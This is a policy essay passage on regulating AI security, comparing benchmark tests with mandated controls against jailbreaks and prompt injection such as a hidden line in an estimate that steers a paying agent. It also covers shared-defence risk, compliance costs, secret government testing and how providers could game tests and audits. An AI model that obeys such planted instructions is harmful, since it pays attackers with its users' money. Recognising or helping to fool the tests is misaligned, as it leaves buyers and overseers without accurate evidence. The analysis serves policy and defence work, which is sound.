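Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. Within two weeks of FAR.AI's first round of tests, three of the four companies had released newer models, and the researchers had to test again. This is a decisive objection to annual certificates for models, but it doesn't apply to tests repeated at every release.

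### Capability and access

A small model with little chemistry knowledge doesn't need the same safeguards against chemical weapons as a leading one. Lehane wants frontier safety requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models, and to leave out startups and small developers. This is sensible if lawmakers define capability in absolute terms, such as performance on a particular set of tasks. If the rules cover only the most capable models of the day, a model will drop out of them when better ones appear, although it can still do everything it could before.

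The White House's reviews may already have a gap of this kind. Semafor cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. An attacker looking for weak safeguards might well start with those.

Capability is also a poor guide to the damage that hidden instructions can do. A weaker model that can pay claims is more dangerous to the insurer than a stronger one that can only read them. Requirements for prompt injection should therefore depend on what an agent can access and change. The objection is a reason to write separate requirements for the two threats.

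### If every provider used the same defence

Engineers worry about common designs because one flaw can break every system that uses them at once. Whether sharing a design is worse than having many designs depends on the attacker.

Suppose four providers each have a 10% chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak for their service this year. If their defences are different and fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they share one defence, the chance that all four fail is 10%. Customers who want to be able to switch to a safe provider after an attack should therefore prefer that providers use different defences.

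The calculation is different for a would-be bomber, who needs only one open door. With four independent defences, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ ≈ 34%

If a shared defence has a 10% chance of failing, and varied defences have a 34% chance that at least one fails, variety helps an attacker who needs to find only one weak provider. In practice, a shared defence would attract more effort from attackers, and its advantage would disappear if that effort raised its chance of failure to 34%.

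A benchmark specifies a result and leaves the method to each company, so it doesn't force companies to share a defence. They can still end up with the same weaknesses if they all train against the same list of attacks. Timm and colleagues found that some attack techniques worked broadly across models and fields while the effectiveness of others varied, so the companies evidently have some weaknesses in common already. The objection is therefore a good argument against prescribing a method but only a moderate one against a shared test.

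### Costs for small companies

A fixed compliance cost is harder on a small firm. A bill of $1 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a company with $10 million in revenue, but 0.01% at one with $10 billion. There is little direct evidence on what AI security rules would cost, but FAR.AI's experience suggests that testing alone is cheap. Its random search against Grok and Gemini cost roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per model, excluding the time spent building the software. Building safeguards good enough to pass the tests, and paying auditors and lawyers, would presumably cost far more.

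Lehane's remedy is to exempt small developers, but an exemption recreates the problem of the weakest provider if a small company offers a powerful model with weak safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, calls on governments to require not only model developers but also services that host models, businesses that build on them (many of which are small), and even users to secure the systems they control.

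The two positions are compatible if small firms have only ordinary security duties and the costly tests apply to the most capable models, whoever sells them. Basing the rules on a model's capability and an agent's access would resolve most of the objection about cost, but a small company with a very capable model would still find them hardest to afford. OpenAI would probably pass tests that some of its competitors would fail, so it has a commercial interest in the rules it recommends.

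### Two requirements for the same threat

The hidden line in the plumber's estimate shows how a rule might work, and how a provider might get around it. A benchmark requirement could read:

> Testers run 200 scenarios that the provider has not seen, on the service as customers buy it. They may make up to 100 attempts in each scenario and adapt each attempt to earlier results. Attacks may succeed in no more than four scenarios.

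A control requirement could read:

> A classifier screens every document and tool result before the model reads it. The provider logs what the classifier blocks and reviews its settings every three months.

The benchmark separates good services from bad ones fairly well. A service that testers could break in 1% of all possible scenarios would pass about 95% of the time. At 2% it would pass about 63% of the time, and at 5% only 2.6%.

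A provider could still pass by luck if it submitted many versions of its service. If the service has a true rate of 5% and the provider submits 20 slightly different versions, each tested on new scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%, and the provider can advertise that one. It could also submit stricter settings than it sells, recognise the testers' traffic and block it, or make its assistant ignore all instructions in documents, including useful ones. If the provider picks the testers, it can pick unskilled ones. To prevent this, testers would have to buy the service under ordinary accounts, publish every submission, include harmless tasks, and answer to someone other than the provider.

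The control requirement is easier to satisfy without improving security. The provider can set the classifier's threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing, train it only on English, and hold a quarterly review that changes no settings. The provider would still pass an audit, because the auditor would find a classifier, a log and the minutes of four meetings. The auditor could plant 50 hostile documents and count how many the classifier catches, but that test would itself be a small benchmark.

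Some controls are harder to fake, such as a rule that no text in a document may determine whom the assistant pays. An auditor can check this in the software, and it holds even against attacks nobody has thought of. A firm could get around it by defining permissions very broadly, for example by letting the assistant pay any registered supplier and registering suppliers without checks. Schulhoff trusts limited permissions and isolated code more than filters, and advises companies to focus their red teaming on the connection between the model and other software.

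A benchmark is the better requirement for filters and refusal training, since only attacks can show how well these defenses work. Permissions and access to weights are better handled by requiring a specific control, because an inspector can read the rule and check that the software enforces it.

### Keeping the test secret

Many proposals rely on a test that companies can't see in advance. The US government has started to set up this kind of testing. In a road map dated 24 July, NIST (2026) describes a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have not seen. NIST keeps the data in an isolated environment so that nobody can train on it, and supplies the same data, measures and scoring to everyone.

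The programme doesn't test security. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, its first three tasks cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with more to follow. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can choose not to take part.

A secret security test would also be harder to run, because testers have to send their attacks on a hosted service through the provider's own servers. The test described above could involve as many as 20,000 prompts, and a provider that stored them would know much of the test before the next round. A contract could forbid storing the prompts, but testers would be wiser to use each scenario in only one round and budget for new ones.

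Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. FAR.AI published enough detail for readers to see that its automated judge missed nearly a quarter of the successful attacks. If a secret benchmark had the same fault, companies and buyers might never know. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing old scenarios after retiring them, at least where they contain nothing dangerous. Even a secret benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, so testers who want to know how a service holds up against a determined attacker need to adapt their attacks as well as hide them.

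### Private testing and public results

The Semafor columnist defends the government's decision to keep its cyber tests confidential. He thinks the tests are mainly meant to give the government early notice of what new models can do, which could help with both attack and defence. Critics reply that no government approves medicines by secret methods or keeps its car safety tests secret.

Each side is right about a different kind of test. A test of how well a model can hack produces knowledge that a foreign government would like to have, so the case for confidentiality holds there, as it does for the text of working attacks. A test of how well a model resists hidden instructions is much closer to a crash test, and its main users are the people who buy the product. The case for keeping a named model's safeguard score confidential is therefore weak.

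In its June blueprint, OpenAI accepted much of this. It proposed that developers publish government evaluators' findings and their own responses. It also wanted agencies to stop using leading models that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators to assess systems as people use them, with safeguards included. AISI's anonymous results give buyers much less information, but companies might stop cooperating if it named them. A law requiring them to participate would let AISI name them without that risk.

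### Raising the requirement and revising the test

In its October blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as models become more capable. This approach answers the objections about age and capability, provided somebody has the authority and staff to carry it out.

OpenAI's June plan proposed only a weak requirement. Once the American testing centre had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. But the centre could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the centre had the capacity to carry out evaluations. It adds that because there are roughly five leading laboratories, government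 assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

The workload looks manageable for a properly funded centre. If five laboratories each released a model every two months, the centre would receive 30 a year. At four weeks per evaluation, that is 120 weeks of work, enough to occupy more than two teams all year without holidays. A centre that fell behind would let models through unexamined, so a developer might benefit from submitting several at once. Pausing the review deadline when the centre is overloaded would remove that incentive, but it would also let an underfunded centre delay a release indefinitely.

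A smaller problem is that revising a benchmark makes its scores harder to compare over time. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear and to revise its standard as attacks and safeguards change. It has left adaptive attacks for a later version. When the test gets harder, a company's score may fall even though its product has improved. Testers can run the old and new versions of the test on the same few models to show buyers how much of the fall comes from the change in the test.
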